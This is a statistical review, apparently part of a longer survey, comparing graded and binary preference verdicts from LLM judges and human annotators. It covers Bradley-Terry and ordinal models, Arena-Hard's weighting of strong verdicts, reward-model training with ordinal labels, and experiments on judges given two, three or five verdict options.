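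Test researchers have a standard way to separate a rater's severity from the quality of the work. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) applies it to ratings of summaries on a five-point scale:

log odds of grade c + 1 over grade c = quality - severity - difficulty of the criterion - threshold of step c

A severe rater is less likely to go up a grade at every step. The thresholds describe how hard each step is, and all raters in a group share them. In comparisons, a rater's severity would be a lean towards one of the two answers, and readiness to say "significantly better" would depend on the spacing between thresholds. Because raters share that spacing, the model would not capture the difference between Opus and GPT-4-Turbo. A model for five-point comparisons would need to let each judge have its own spacing.

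### How consistently people grade a difference

Few studies of people report agreement on the direction of a preference separately from agreement on its strength. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared answers to their own ChatGPT queries on a five-point scale. Only one answer in each pair drew on stored information about the participant. Ten people returned after three days and judged 75 of their pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

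They preferred the same answer again in 34 of the 46 pairs they had first called "much better" (73.9 per cent), but in only 17 of the 29 they had called "slightly better" (58.6 per cent). Yorke's reruns showed the same pattern. With so few pairs, though, the 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 22 points, and the study does not report how often people repeated the grade itself.

Agreement between people is lower still. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) analysed MultiPref, a set of 10,000 pairs that four annotators each judged with options like Arena-Hard's. The weighted kappa was 0.27. On 11 per cent of pairs, at least one annotator significantly preferred the first answer while another significantly preferred the second.

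Annotators may therefore disagree about which response is better even when one of them strongly prefers it. Most of these disagreements were not mistakes. Zhang and colleagues examined samples from MultiPref and a similar dataset and found that factors such as length, complexity or an ambiguous prompt contributed to more than three quarters of the disagreements. In one example, a user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift, and the annotators chose between a 356-word answer and a 53-word one. Someone who wants a quick opinion and someone who wants advice can strongly prefer different answers.

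Some datasets report much higher agreement, largely because their makers removed the disagreements. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), three to five annotators graded each pair from -3 to 3, with no zero. The researchers kept the three grades closest together and dropped the pair if those still differed by more than 2. The remaining grades had a kappa of 0.89. *HelpSteer2* (2024), which describes an earlier dataset of helpfulness ratings, reports that agreement rose from 0.47 to 0.71 after the researchers kept only the three closest ratings.

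The same filter undermines apparently strong evidence that the strength of a preference predicts agreement. *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) tests whether a held-out annotator in HelpSteer3-Preference chooses the same winner as the other annotators when those others agree with each other. The held-out annotator did so 96.35 per cent of the time when the others had a weak preference, and 100 per cent of the time when they had a moderate or strong one.

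But the filter guarantees that 100 per cent if the data contain only the three grades that Wang and colleagues kept. Suppose two annotators give grades of 2 and 3. A third who preferred the other answer would have to give -1 or lower, at least 4 away from the 3, so the filter would exclude the pair. The third can disagree about the winner without exceeding the limit only when both of the others give a grade of 1.

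People also differ in how often they choose the ends of a scale, and survey researchers call a consistent tendency to choose them an extreme response style. *Mixture Random-Effect IRT Models for Controlling Extreme Response Style on Rating Scales* notes that researchers usually assume this style is stable over time and does not depend on the question's topic. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements, the share of ratings that were either 1 or 5 ranged from 10 per cent for one annotator to 81 per cent for another. When the annotators compared pairs instead, the share of ties ranged from 0 to 25.7 per cent.

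Training may affect how strongly annotators state their preferences. In HelpSteer3-Preference, annotators at Scale AI most often gave grades near 2 in either direction, while those at Translated, another company, gave more slight preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have taught its annotators, deliberately or not, to give stronger verdicts. But Translated's annotators worked on multilingual prompts, which may have been easier and produced more similar answers, so it's unclear from the data which explanation is right.

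If the same mix of annotators judges every candidate, these differences mostly add noise. They become a bias when different groups judge different candidates, because a group that uses "much better" more freely can change the ranking.

### Repeated runs, several judges and clearer labels

Ayyagari recommends running each judge at least five times and publishing a range for how often its verdicts change. Repetition helps with verdicts near the boundary between two scores. If a judge calls an answer a large loss in 70 per cent of runs and a small loss in the rest, the majority verdict from five independent runs will be a large loss 84 per cent of the time. Averaging the five scores is better for a benchmark, because it preserves the judge's uncertainty instead of turning it into a definite large loss. Yorke did not test whether majority verdicts reduce the instability.

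Repeated runs do little to reduce the uncertainty that comes from the choice of prompts, the other main source. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as judge, Ayyagari could not reliably tell apart the models in four to six of the nine neighbouring pairs on a ten-model leaderboard, mainly because another set of prompts would have given somewhat different scores. An evaluator who can collect five times as many verdicts may therefore learn more about the ranking from new prompts than from reruns, although reruns are still needed to tell whether a verdict on a particular answer is stable.

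Using several judges reduces the influence of where any one judge draws the line. Feng and colleagues found that panels of models improved consistency by up to 15 per cent, and that asking a single judge to write its own criteria first reduced contradictions by 16.1 per cent when the order of the responses was swapped. But Feng and colleagues recorded only the winner or a tie, so neither result shows that judges became more consistent about the strength of a preference.

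A simple average also treats all judges as equally good. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth*, show that this can bias a ranking, and that more data then make the wrong ranking look more certain. They multiply the difference in strength in the Bradley-Terry formula by a sensitivity for each judge:

P(judge k prefers i to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(-g_k (s_i - s_j)))

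A judge with a sensitivity g_k near zero chooses almost at random and has little influence on the result. The method estimates the sensitivities from the verdicts, without correct answers, so it can't detect an error that all the judges share. It also doesn't use grades, so a judge that calls every loss a large one could still have a high sensitivity because it picks winners consistently.

Clearer labels can show raters where one point on the scale ends and the next begins. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models rate the toxicity and sentiment of sentences, using instructions of varying detail. The longest instructions described the points on the scale and added examples and a procedure for reasoning. For toxicity, they reduced the average gap between the models' and people's ratings from 0.21 to 0.12 points on a seven-point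 scale. For sentiment, on which the models already agreed closely with people, they made almost no difference. Descriptions therefore seem to help most when the judgement is subjective, though the examples may have contributed as much as the descriptions.

These were ratings of single sentences, and the same instructions may work differently for comparisons. Detailed wording can also shift judges' thresholds without making them more accurate. In a second task, the models decided whether answers to exam questions were correct. Detailed instructions hardly changed their accuracy, but the share of their errors that came from accepting wrong answers fell by 28.9 percentage points. Switching to another model changed that share by up to 56.1 points, so an evaluator who defines "much worse" carefully still has to check how each new judge applies the definition.

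## Graded and binary judgements in statistical theory

The strength of a preference helps to rank models if strong verdicts pick the better model more reliably than slight ones, and if the scoring rule gives strong verdicts a suitable weight. Strong verdicts were more stable in Yorke's reruns, which makes it plausible that they are more reliable, but the reruns don't establish how much weight they should have.

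An analyst can reduce five-point labels to wins, ties and losses, but can't recover the labels from those results. The best possible method that uses grades can't do worse than the best method that uses only winners, because it can always ignore the extra information.

A fixed weighting can do worse than a plain win rate. Arena-Hard always counts a large verdict three times, so its score is noisier than a win rate if the strength labels are mostly noise. The principle also applies only to a single set of verdicts. If judges choose winners less carefully when they also have to grade the strength of each preference, binary questions could still produce better data.

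### When strength labels add only noise

In *When Less Is More*, Xu and colleagues prove that binarised verdicts can recover a ranking faster than the graded verdicts they came from. Their model has no ties. Let d be the difference in strength between items i and j. In the version that matches the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of each verdict is proportional to

exp(d/2 + c_k) if i wins by grade k

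exp(-d/2 + c_k) if j wins by grade k

The number c_k determines how common grade k is, and it is the same in both directions. The result depends on the assumption that c_k does not change with d. With two grades, the share of i's wins that are large is exp(c_2) / (exp(c_1) + exp(c_2)), which does not depend on d.

Suppose 30 per cent of a candidate's wins and 30 per cent of its losses are by a large margin, whether it beats the baseline 51 per cent of the time or 95 per cent. Then, once we know which model won each comparison, the strength labels add no information about the gap between the models.

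The proof concerns the counting method, which adds up each item's verdicts and ranks items by their totals. The graded version adds the grades, counting losses as negative, while the binarised version adds 1 for each win and subtracts 1 for each loss. Both find the right order with enough data, but they differ in how many comparisons they need.

For two nearly equal models, the number of comparisons needed is proportional to the average squared weight divided by the square of the average weight. Binary scoring gives every verdict a weight of 1, so its ratio is 1. With 30 per cent large verdicts, the other ratios are:

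| | Weights 1 and 2 | Weights 1 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 2 = 1.3 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.6 |
| Average squared weight | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 1.9 | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 9 = 3.4 |
| Comparisons needed, relative to binary scoring | 1.9 / 1.3² = 1.12 | 3.4 / 1.6² = 1.33 |

An evaluator who uses weights of 1 and 3 would need about 1,330 comparisons to order the models as reliably as binary scoring does with 1,000. Xu and colleagues express the ratio of these two numbers as 1 + 1/SNR, where SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, is the square of the average weight divided by the variance of the weights.

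They also find that if the top grade counts K times as much as the lowest, the SNR can't fall below 4K/(K - 1)². For K = 3 the minimum is 3, so near an even match the graded count never needs more than 1.33 times as many comparisons as the binary count. This is the same limit as the loss of a quarter of the effective sample size under Arena-Hard's weights. The limit can be much higher for long scales, such as 5.8 times as many for badminton scores, where the winning margin can reach 21 points.

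The ratio is higher when the models are unequal. If one model wins a share p of the comparisons, Xu and colleagues' formula gives a ratio of 1 + 1/(4p(1 - p) × SNR). For weights of 1 and 3 and a win rate of 80 per cent, the ratio rises from 1.33 to 1.51. This matters less in practice, since it takes few comparisons to tell such unequal models apart.

If graded scoring needs a fixed multiple of the comparisons that binary scoring needs, the ratio between their error rates grows as comparisons are added, which is why binary data is described in the proof as converging faster. For a model that wins 55 per cent of its comparisons, the chance of ranking it below its opponent after 400 comparisons is about 2.2 per cent with binary scoring and 4.1 per cent with weights of 1 and 3. After 1,000 comparisons, the chances are about 0.07 and 0.29 per cent, so the error rate with graded scoring has gone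 from about twice the binary rate to about four times.

In simulations of two items by Xu and colleagues, the graded count can do better than the binary count when there are few comparisons. This is probably because wins and losses often balance exactly in a small sample, which their calculation treats as a failure to find the better item, while a sum of grades balances less often. With 40 items and at least 50 comparisons per pair, the binarised data gave fewer misordered pairs in every setting they tried. They generated the data from the model itself, so the results support the algebra but not the assumption about strength labels.

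In this model the grades have no bearing on d, so a correctly specified maximum likelihood fit gives the same answer with or without them. The theorem is about adding up grades with fixed weights, so it doesn't contradict the principle that more information can't hurt the best method.

### How realistic is the assumption?

To motivate their model, Xu and colleagues examined winning margins in an NBA season, differences between users' film ratings in the MovieLens dataset, and differences between GPT-4's ratings of chatbot answers. In all three, large differences were rarer than small ones. This supports making the higher grades less common, but it doesn't test whether the grades are independent of the gap. To test that, they would have to check whether very unequal pairs produce a larger share of big margins than close pairs do, as one would expect in basketball.

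They also compared the count of signs with the sum of the rating differences on MovieLens. For each pair of popular films, they took users who had rated the two films differently and used the ratings from 70 per cent of them to predict which film the rest preferred. The count of signs gave more accurate predictions.

However, the test favours binary scoring, because it checks only which film each remaining user rated higher. Suppose 60 per cent of users rate film A one star above film B, and 40 per cent rate B three stars above A. Counting how many users prefer each film gives A, which is the right prediction for about 60 per cent of the remaining users. Adding up the star differences gives B, which has the higher average rating, but the test does not measure average ratings.

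### When a large verdict is better evidence

Now suppose that strength labels do depend on the gap between the models. The difference a judge perceives between two answers varies randomly, following a normal curve with a standard deviation of 1. The judge says "much better" when the perceived difference is more than 1 in either direction, and "slightly better" otherwise. There are no ties. As the gap grows, the curve shifts and more of it lies beyond the boundary for a large win.

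A good score responds strongly to a change in the gap and varies little by chance. Its efficiency is the square of its response divided by its variance. If we could see the exact perceived difference each time and use it as the score, a gap of 1 would raise the average score by 1 and the variance would be 1, so the efficiency would be 1.

We can calculate the efficiency of the other scores near an even match from the height of the normal curve, which is 0.399 at its centre and 0.242 at a distance of 1. A small increase in the gap raises the chance of a win at a rate of 0.399 and lowers the chance of a loss at the same rate, so a binary score responds at a rate of 0.798. The balance of large wins over large losses changes at a rate of 2 × 0.242 = 0.484. If a large verdict has a weight of w, then

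response = 0.798 + 0.484 × (w - 1)

variance = 0.683 + 0.317 × w²

The variance uses the shares of slight and large verdicts in an even match, which are 68.3 and 31.7 per cent.

| Weights of slight and large verdicts | Response | Variance | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 (binary) | 0.798 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.282 | 1.95 | 0.84 |
| 1 and 3 | 1.766 | 3.54 | 0.88 |
| 1 and 3.3 (best) | 1.911 | 4.14 | 0.88 |
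| 0 and 1 (large verdicts only) | 0.484 | 0.32 | 0.74 |

For this judge, binary scoring needs 1.38 times as many comparisons as scoring with weights of 1 and 3, and it does worse than discarding every slight verdict. Arena-Hard's weights are almost ideal here, but they waste a quarter of the data when the judge fits the model of Xu and colleagues.

Both cases are illustrations, not measurements of any real judge. Near an even match their labels look almost the same, with 30 per cent large verdicts in one and 32 per cent in the other. The choice of weights therefore depends on how often each grade favours the better model, which an evaluator can't work out from the share of large verdicts.

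Suppose the better model leads by 0.2 in the normal example, so it wins 58 per cent of the comparisons. It wins about 65 per cent of those with large verdicts and 55 per cent of those with slight ones, whereas under the assumption of Xu and colleagues it would win 58 per cent of both. The odds are 1.84 to 1 for large verdicts and 1.20 to 1 for slight ones. The best weights are proportional to the logarithms of these odds, so a large verdict should count 3.3 times as much as a slight one.

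Real judges may lie between these two cases. Suppose 30 per cent of verdicts are large and the models are close. Giving slight verdicts a weight of 1 and large verdicts a weight of 3 then beats binary scoring if large verdicts exceed 50 per cent accuracy by at least 1.7 times the margin of slight ones. With weights of 1 and 2, the required ratio falls to 1.4. For example, if slight verdicts favour the better model 52 per cent of the time, large verdicts must favour it at least 53.4 per cent of the time for a weight of 3 to beat binary scoring.

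### Models for ties

Instead of choosing weights, an evaluator can fit a model that estimates from the data how the verdicts relate to the gap. The simplest such models add a tie to the Bradley-Terry model. The statisticians P. V. Rao and Lawrence Kupper proposed one in 1967, with a threshold h below which the judge can't tell the two competitors apart:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(s_i - s_j - h)))

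The probability that j beats i has the same form with the strengths exchanged, and the remaining probability is that of a tie. When h = 0, ties have probability zero and the model reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

Roger Davidson's model of 1970 instead gives ties their own share of the total. If we write π_i for exp(s_i),

P(i beats j) = π_i / (π_i + π_j + v√(π_i π_j))

The probability of a tie has numerator v√(π_i π_j) and the same denominator. If we leave out ties, the odds of a win against a loss are the same as in the Bradley-Terry model.

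In both models, ties become less common as the gap in strength grows, but at different rates. If 30 per cent of comparisons between equal competitors end in a tie, Rao and Kupper's model predicts 59 per cent wins, 24 per cent ties and 17 per cent losses for a difference in strength of 1. Davidson's predicts 53, 28 and 19 per cent.

Neither model fits votes on chatbots very well. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, applied both to Chatbot Arena and found errors of more than 10 per cent for ties. With a single threshold, any two pairs with the same gap in strength must tie equally often. They gave each chatbot its own parameters for ties, so that the threshold for a pair depends on both chatbots, and this reduced the errors by about a factor of a hundred.

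The extra parameters describe the data better, but describing ties better does not necessarily improve the ranking. The threshold may reflect features of the questions people asked. Tang and colleagues found that draws depend more on how easy a query is than on how close the models are, which would help explain why one threshold is not enough.

### Models for all five grades

The ordered logit model extends Rao and Kupper's idea to any number of grades. It places the verdicts in order from a large loss to a large win and puts a threshold t_k between each grade and the next:

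P(grade k or lower) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(t_k - (s_i - s_j))))

A five-point scale has four thresholds. If the scale is symmetric, only two are free: the edge of a tie and the boundary between "slightly better" and "much better". The program estimates them together with the strengths, so nobody has to decide in advance how far apart the grades are.

Cattelan (2012), in *Models for Paired Comparison Data*, gives an example with three outcomes and a normal curve instead of a logistic one. In a survey, 303 students in Vienna compared six universities where they might spend a semester abroad. The estimated strengths were 0.998 for London and 0.566 for Paris, with a tie threshold of 0.153. From these, the model predicts that 61 per cent of students prefer London, 28 per cent prefer Paris and 11 per cent have no preference. The observed figures were 61, 30 and 9 per cent.

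When Cattelan instead counted each tie as half a win for each university, the ranking stayed the same and London's strength changed only from 0.998 to 0.982. This simpler treatment could matter more with more ties or closer competitors.

Thresholds can also account for the way judges use a scale. Cattelan describes versions of these models in which the thresholds differ between people who share the same underlying preferences. Such a model could handle judges as different as GPT-4-Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, because the additional large losses a strict judge assigns would not automatically lower the candidate's estimated strength.

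The ordered logit model also implies weights, although nobody sets them. Near an even match without ties, if a share q of verdicts is large, the best weight for a large verdict relative to a slight one is

(2 - q) / (1 - q)

This gives a large verdict 2.1 times the weight of a slight one if 10 per cent of verdicts are large, 2.4 times if 30 per cent are, and 3 times if half are. When a judge often says "much better", only very small differences remain in the "slightly better" grade, so a slight verdict is weak evidence. Under this model, a fixed weight of three suits only a judge that calls half of all differences large.

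The best weight also depends on the shape of the curve. With 32 per cent large verdicts, it is 3.3 under the normal curve and 2.5 under the logistic curve. The logistic curve has heavier tails, so extreme impressions occur more often by chance and are weaker evidence of a real gap. Both weights are above one because both models link the strength label to the gap. An evaluator who fits either model has already rejected the assumption of Xu and colleagues, so the model's fit is worth checking.

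### Agresti's model and the cost of counting verdicts three times

Agresti's adjacent-categories model compares each grade with the one next to it. If the grades run from 1 for a large loss to 5 for a large win,

log(P(grade k + 1) / P(grade k)) = a_k + (s_i - s_j)

When i becomes stronger, the odds of each grade against the one below it rise by the same factor. A slight win is two steps above a slight loss, and a large win is four steps above a large loss. If a slight win for i is three times as likely as a slight loss, a large win must be nine times as likely as a large loss. With three grades, this is Davidson's model, except that strength is measured in a different unit.

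The typewriter ribbon data show how quickly these odds grow. Comparing ribbons 3 and 4, 12 secretaries strongly preferred ribbon 3, 13 moderately and one mildly, while only one preferred ribbon 4, and that preference was moderate. Under Agresti's model with evenly spaced grades, the estimated odds that a preference favours ribbon 3 are 3.4 to 1 if it is mild, 11.5 to 1 if it is moderate and 38.9 to 1 if it is strong. When he estimated the spacing from the data, the odds were 8.1, 12.4 and 25.9 to 1.

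The ordered logit and adjacent-categories models fitted the ribbon data about equally well, with misfit statistics of 49.8 and 48.2 respectively (lower is better).

When every competitor has the same number of comparisons against the same opponents, the adjacent-categories model, fitted by maximum likelihood, ranks them by average score. With evenly spaced scores, this gives the same order as linear scoring. If the grades are scored -3, -1, 0, 1 and 3, the model ranks competitors by their average on that scale.

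Arena-Hard also gives large wins and losses three times the weight of small ones, but it can produce a different order. Suppose candidate R has 70 small wins and 30 small losses, while candidate T has 58 large wins and 42 large losses. R's average is (70 - 30) / 100 = 0.40 and T's is (174 - 126) / 100 = 0.48, so the adjacent-categories model puts T first. Arena-Hard puts R first, with a weighted win rate of 70 per cent against 58 per cent for T. The order changes because Arena-Hard divides by the total weight, which is 300 for T and 100 for R.

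Records this different would suggest that no model with shared grade frequencies fits both candidates. But they also show that "a large verdict counts three times" does not fully describe a method. Agresti's model treats a large win as one event, whose probability rises with the gap. Arena-Hard's program instead enters three separate wins, each with probability p, so a large win has likelihood p³ and a small win has likelihood p.

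Those numbers can't be the probabilities of the possible verdicts. For an even match without ties, the two large verdicts would have 0.125 each and the two small ones 0.5 each, which adds up to 1.25. The fit gives a usable summary of the record, but it doesn't model how the judge chooses among the labels, so it can't be used to test whether a weight of three is too high or too low.

### Fixed weights against estimated thresholds

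Developers face the same choice when they train reward models, which score each answer by how much people are likely to prefer it. The difference between two scores then serves as the difference in strength. HelpSteer2 multiplies each preference's contribution to training by 3, 2 or 1 depending on its grade, much as Arena-Hard does with large verdicts.

In *Beyond Binary Preferences*, Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared these fixed weights with an ordered logit model that learned its thresholds during training. They used three base models and two datasets with grades from -3 to 3, and tested each trained reward model on two benchmarks that measure whether it picks the better answer. The learned thresholds beat the fixed weights in nine of the twelve comparisons, with an average gain of about 1.8 percentage points.

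The gain is uneven. On the RewardBench benchmark, each method scored higher in three of the six comparisons, and most of the average gain came from one Llama model, which improved from 75.7 to 84.3 per cent. Learned thresholds look like a sensible default, but these results don't rule out that fixed weights work as well for some models and datasets.

The learned thresholds made a larger difference when the aim was to predict the grade itself. On 448 test pairs, the model that learned them predicted the exact grade 29.7 per cent of the time and came within one step 72.5 per cent of the time. Afsharrad and colleagues also fitted thresholds to the model trained with fixed weights, after its training, and the corresponding figures were 10.9 and 37.1 per cent. Training with fixed weights had evidently not produced score differences that matched the size of people's preferences.

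In another test, Afsharrad and colleagues moved labels by one grade to imitate judges who use the scale differently. Even when they moved every label, the average score on RewardBench stayed between 80.8 and 84.6 per cent, because the thresholds could adjust. This is encouraging for evaluations whose judges differ in severity, although a consistent shift is easier to correct than one that varies from prompt to prompt.

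### Ranking without a model of the judge

Each of these models assumes a particular curve or pattern that connects strengths to verdicts. Frauen, Deviyani and colleagues (2026), in *Nonparametric LLM Evaluation from Preference Data*, avoid that assumption. They first decide which quantity the ranking should report, and then estimate it from the probability of each verdict on each prompt. The evaluator chooses how much each verdict counts for either side:

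score of i against j = sum over verdicts of (weight of the verdict × its probability)

Averaging this score over prompts and opponents gives a ranking. Different kinds of tie can have different weights. By default, "both good" counts as a full win for both models, and "both bad" counts as nothing for either. A user with a five-point scale could add a separate penalty for large losses without a matching bonus for large wins.

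A machine learning program estimates the probabilities, and it can use a language model's judgement as one of its inputs. Errors in these estimates would bias the ranking, so Frauen and colleagues correct them with the observed verdicts. Verdicts on pairs that judges rarely saw get more weight in the correction because they also represent the verdicts nobody collected.

The correction matters most for the margins of error. In a simulation with 1,000 prompts and a ranking by average win probability, intervals meant to contain the true scores 95 per cent of the time did so only 17 per cent of the time without the correction and 94 per cent with it. For a Bradley-Terry-type score, the correction raised coverage from 9 to 90 per cent.

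Frauen and colleagues also suggest a score that counts only clear wins, meaning prompts on which a model's chance of beating its opponent exceeds some limit, such as 70 per cent. A model could win clearly in this sense even if the judge never chose "much better", as long as the judge consistently found it slightly better.

This approach suits the argument from stakes because it gives valid margins of error for whatever weights the evaluator chooses. It is less useful for the argument from separation because it doesn't identify the weights that would best separate the models.

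### Why another theory favours finer labels

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2024) prove in *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* that finer labels give better guarantees than binary ones for training a reward model, which is nearly the opposite of what Xu and colleagues conclude. The subtitle, *Wisdom of the Crowd*, refers to a contest in which 787 people guessed the weight of an ox. Their guesses varied widely, but the average was within a pound of the true weight.

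The theory turns each label into a number between 0 and 1. A full preference for the first answer is 1, a tie is 0.5 and a full preference for the second is 0. It then assumes that the labels are right on average:

average label = share of the population that prefers the first answer

"Slightly better" might be worth 0.75. Liu and colleagues suggest telling annotators that the label means 75 per cent of people would prefer the answer, so that the words match the number.

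If the assumption holds, finer labels vary less at random. Suppose 80 per cent of people prefer the first answer. Binary labels must then be 1 in 80 per cent of cases and 0 in the rest, which gives a variance of 0.16. With a tie available, annotators could give 1 in 60 per cent of cases and 0.5 in 40 per cent. The average is still 0.8, but the variance falls to 0.06. With steps of 0.25, they could give 0.75 in 80 per cent of cases and 1 in 20 per cent, for a variance of 0.01.

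A model trained on less noisy labels is less likely to learn the noise. Liu and colleagues express this through Rademacher complexity, which measures how closely a class of models can fit random noise. A lower value gives a stronger guarantee that models which fit their training data will also work on new data. They prove that finer labels never raise this complexity above its value for binary labels. The theorem concerns only this guarantee, so finer labels may not improve every training run.

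Experiments testing the theory used labels generated from a large reward model's scores in a way that made the theory's assumption true. A small Llama model trained on binary labels was right on 76.7 per cent of pairs from a separate benchmark, compared with 80.2 per cent when trained on three levels and 81.0 per cent on five. For a small Gemma model the figures were 82.4, 85.8 and 85.8 per cent. Most of the gain came from adding ties as a third level.

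The two theories differ in where the noise comes from. Xu and colleagues model a graded verdict as a binary verdict with a random strength attached, so removing the strength removes noise. Liu and colleagues model a binary label as a random draw based on a graded label. In their model, an annotator who would have given a grade of 0.75 picks the first answer three times out of four, so asking for the grade avoids the noise of the draw.

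They also compare different things. Xu and colleagues binarise existing verdicts, which turns every slight preference into a full one in the same direction. Liu and colleagues compare two ways of asking. They mention merging "slightly better" with "better" and object that it loses information, but their theorem doesn't cover it, because merged labels are generally no longer right on average. In the example above with labels of 0.75 and 1, every label favours the first answer, so binarising would identify the popular answer without error and lose only the information that a fifth of people disagree. This loss matters if the aim is to estimate the size of the majority rather than just to find the winner.

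The assumption that labels are right on average is demanding, because it requires "slightly better" to describe how many people agree, while most judges probably use it to describe the size of the difference. Suppose two answers are identical except that one has a spelling mistake. Nearly everyone would prefer the clean answer, but only slightly. A judge who calls it "slightly better" gives a label of 0.75, when under the theory it should be close to 1. Assigning a different number to "slightly better" can't fix this, because judges may also use that label for a pair on which people are evenly divided.

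### Learning what each label is worth

An evaluator can check either assumption. Sood (2026), in *From Scores to Signs*, argues that discarding the size of a difference loses useful information only if the judge measures that size reliably. He examined 480 chatbot answers that GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5 had both scored, and treated GPT-5 as the trusted judge. GPT-4.1-nano gave 61 per cent of the answers a score of 0.85, and its scores correlated with GPT-5's at only 0.39. But when it scored two answers differently, GPT-5 agreed on which was better 73.6 per cent of the time.

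Sood therefore proposes calibrating a cheaper judge's outputs against a trusted judge. The trusted judge assesses a small sample of the comparisons, and for each possible output of the cheaper judge, the evaluator records the share of comparisons in which the trusted judge prefers the candidate. The evaluator then replaces each of the cheaper judge's outputs in the full set with the corresponding share. The average of these shares estimates the win rate that the trusted judge would have produced.

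The same procedure would work for five labels. If the trusted judge preferred the candidate in 85 per cent of its large wins and 60 per cent of its small ones, a large win would count as 0.85 of a win and a small one as 0.60. If both figures were 70 per cent, the grades would have no effect on the score, as Xu and colleagues recommend on theoretical grounds. The sample has to resemble the full set, though. A judge's large verdicts may be reliable for code and unreliable for poetry, and a single table of values would then be wrong for both.

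## Graded and binary judgements in experiments

Theory leaves open whether real judges pick the winner as well when they must also grade their preference, and whether their strong preferences are right more often than their slight ones. Experiments with language model judges have addressed both questions, and training experiments have compared several ways of using the same strength labels.

### The same judge with two, three or five verdicts

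Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B judge the same pairs of answers using three sets of permitted verdicts. The first set had only A and B, the second added a tie, and the third had five verdicts worded as in Arena-Hard. The models judged every pair in both orders, with or without an explanation before the verdict.

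The pairs came from RewardBench, which has 2,985 pairs with a known better answer, and from MT-bench, where the accuracy test used 1,132 pairs on which all human judges agreed. Picking the correct winner earned 1 point, and calling a tie earned half a point.

| Judge | RewardBench, 2 / 3 / 5 verdicts | MT-bench, 2 / 3 / 5 verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, explains first | 88.6 / 88.9 / 88.8% | 87.3 / 86.6 / 84.7% |
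| GPT-4o, verdict only | 90.5 / 90.4 / 89.5% | 85.9 / 85.4 / 85.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, explains first | 74.2 / 73.2 / 70.0% | 80.0 / 78.1 / 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, verdict only | 68.6 / 66.3 / 58.5% | 76.5 / 70.8 / 64.8% |

Judges were more accurate with two possible verdicts than with five in seven of the eight comparisons. Comparing three verdicts with five best tests the effect of the strength labels, because both scales allow a tie. Going from three to five, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by at most 1.9 points and once rose by 0.4, while Llama's fell by between 1.0 and 7.8. Grading the difference therefore made the weaker judge noticeably worse at picking the winner. Gao and colleagues had suspected the same of the open models in their comparison. Both judges date from 2024, and a stronger judge may lose no accuracy.

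This test was unlikely to favour five verdicts, because it checks only the direction of a preference and its MT-bench pairs were ones on which people agreed. Wang, Zhang and Choi also measured the mean squared error (the average squared difference) between the judges' predictions and the average human vote on all 1,814 MT-bench pairs, including those that divided people. For GPT-4o without an explanation, the error fell from 0.101 with two verdicts to 0.087 with five. On RewardBench, where every pair has one right answer, it rose from 0.077 to 0.106. Five verdicts may therefore be better at showing how divided people are, even if they don't help to pick winners.

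The study measured agreement on individual pairs, so it doesn't show which scale ranks models best. In a separate test on human preferences graded for strength, GPT-4o and Llama showed severe position bias, and the judges' uncertainty was unrelated to how much the annotators disagreed.

### How a binary question can express strength

A language model assigns a probability to every possible verdict before it prints one. Evaluators usually keep only the most probable verdict, but they can average the probabilities instead. All the figures in the table use these averages.

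Suppose a judge has to answer A or B. On one prompt, it gives A a probability of 95 per cent when A comes first and 40 per cent when A comes second. It prints one win for each, which counts as a tie, although the average probability of 67.5 per cent favours A. On another prompt, the probabilities for A are 55 and 52 per cent. The judge prints two wins for A, although the average of 53.5 per cent is close to even. The printed verdicts therefore favour A more on the second prompt, even though the judge's average probability for A is higher on the first.

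Averaging the judge's possible verdicts was more accurate than keeping the most probable one in 92 of 120 cases, including tests where the judge scored the answers instead of choosing between them. When GPT-4o had two possible verdicts and gave no explanation, averaging raised its accuracy on RewardBench from 89.7 to 90.5 per cent. Averaging helped Llama more, raising its accuracy from 68.9 to 74.2 per cent when it did give an explanation.

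Much of the gain came from how the two orders were combined. With three verdicts, Llama scored 56.7 per cent when the program took the most probable verdict in each order and then merged the two. Adding the probabilities from both orders before taking the most probable verdict raised this to 73.1 per cent, and a full average reached 73.2. The judge was often more confident in one order than in the other, so its contradictory verdicts still contained useful information.

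However, these probabilities describe how confident the judge is, not how much better one answer is than the other. A judge may be 97 per cent sure that a price with a currency sign is better than the same price without one, even though the sign hardly matters. The probabilities could help to separate models, but they are a poor substitute for a "much worse" rating for penalising harmful answers. They are also only a rough guide to human disagreement. On MT-bench, the rank correlation between the spread of GPT-4o's probabilities and the spread of people's verdicts was at most 0.27.

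Asking a judge for an explanation before its verdict removes most of the information in its probabilities. On a scale from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's verdict on RewardBench was 0.065 without an explanation and 0.002 with one. After explaining, the model put nearly all its probability on one verdict. Arena-Hard's judge writes its own answer and an explanation before its verdict, so reading its probabilities would probably add little.

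A longer scale also helps only if the judge uses the extra steps. Wang, Zhang and Choi had GPT-4o score each answer on its own, first from 1 to 9 and then from 1 to 99. The longer scale lowered accuracy on RewardBench from 84.0 to 81.7 per cent when they took the most probable score, but raised it from 85.2 to 86.5 per cent when they rounded the average score to a whole number. GPT-4o strongly favoured multiples of five, so its most probable score often hid small differences that the average preserved.

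### Turning score differences into win probabilities

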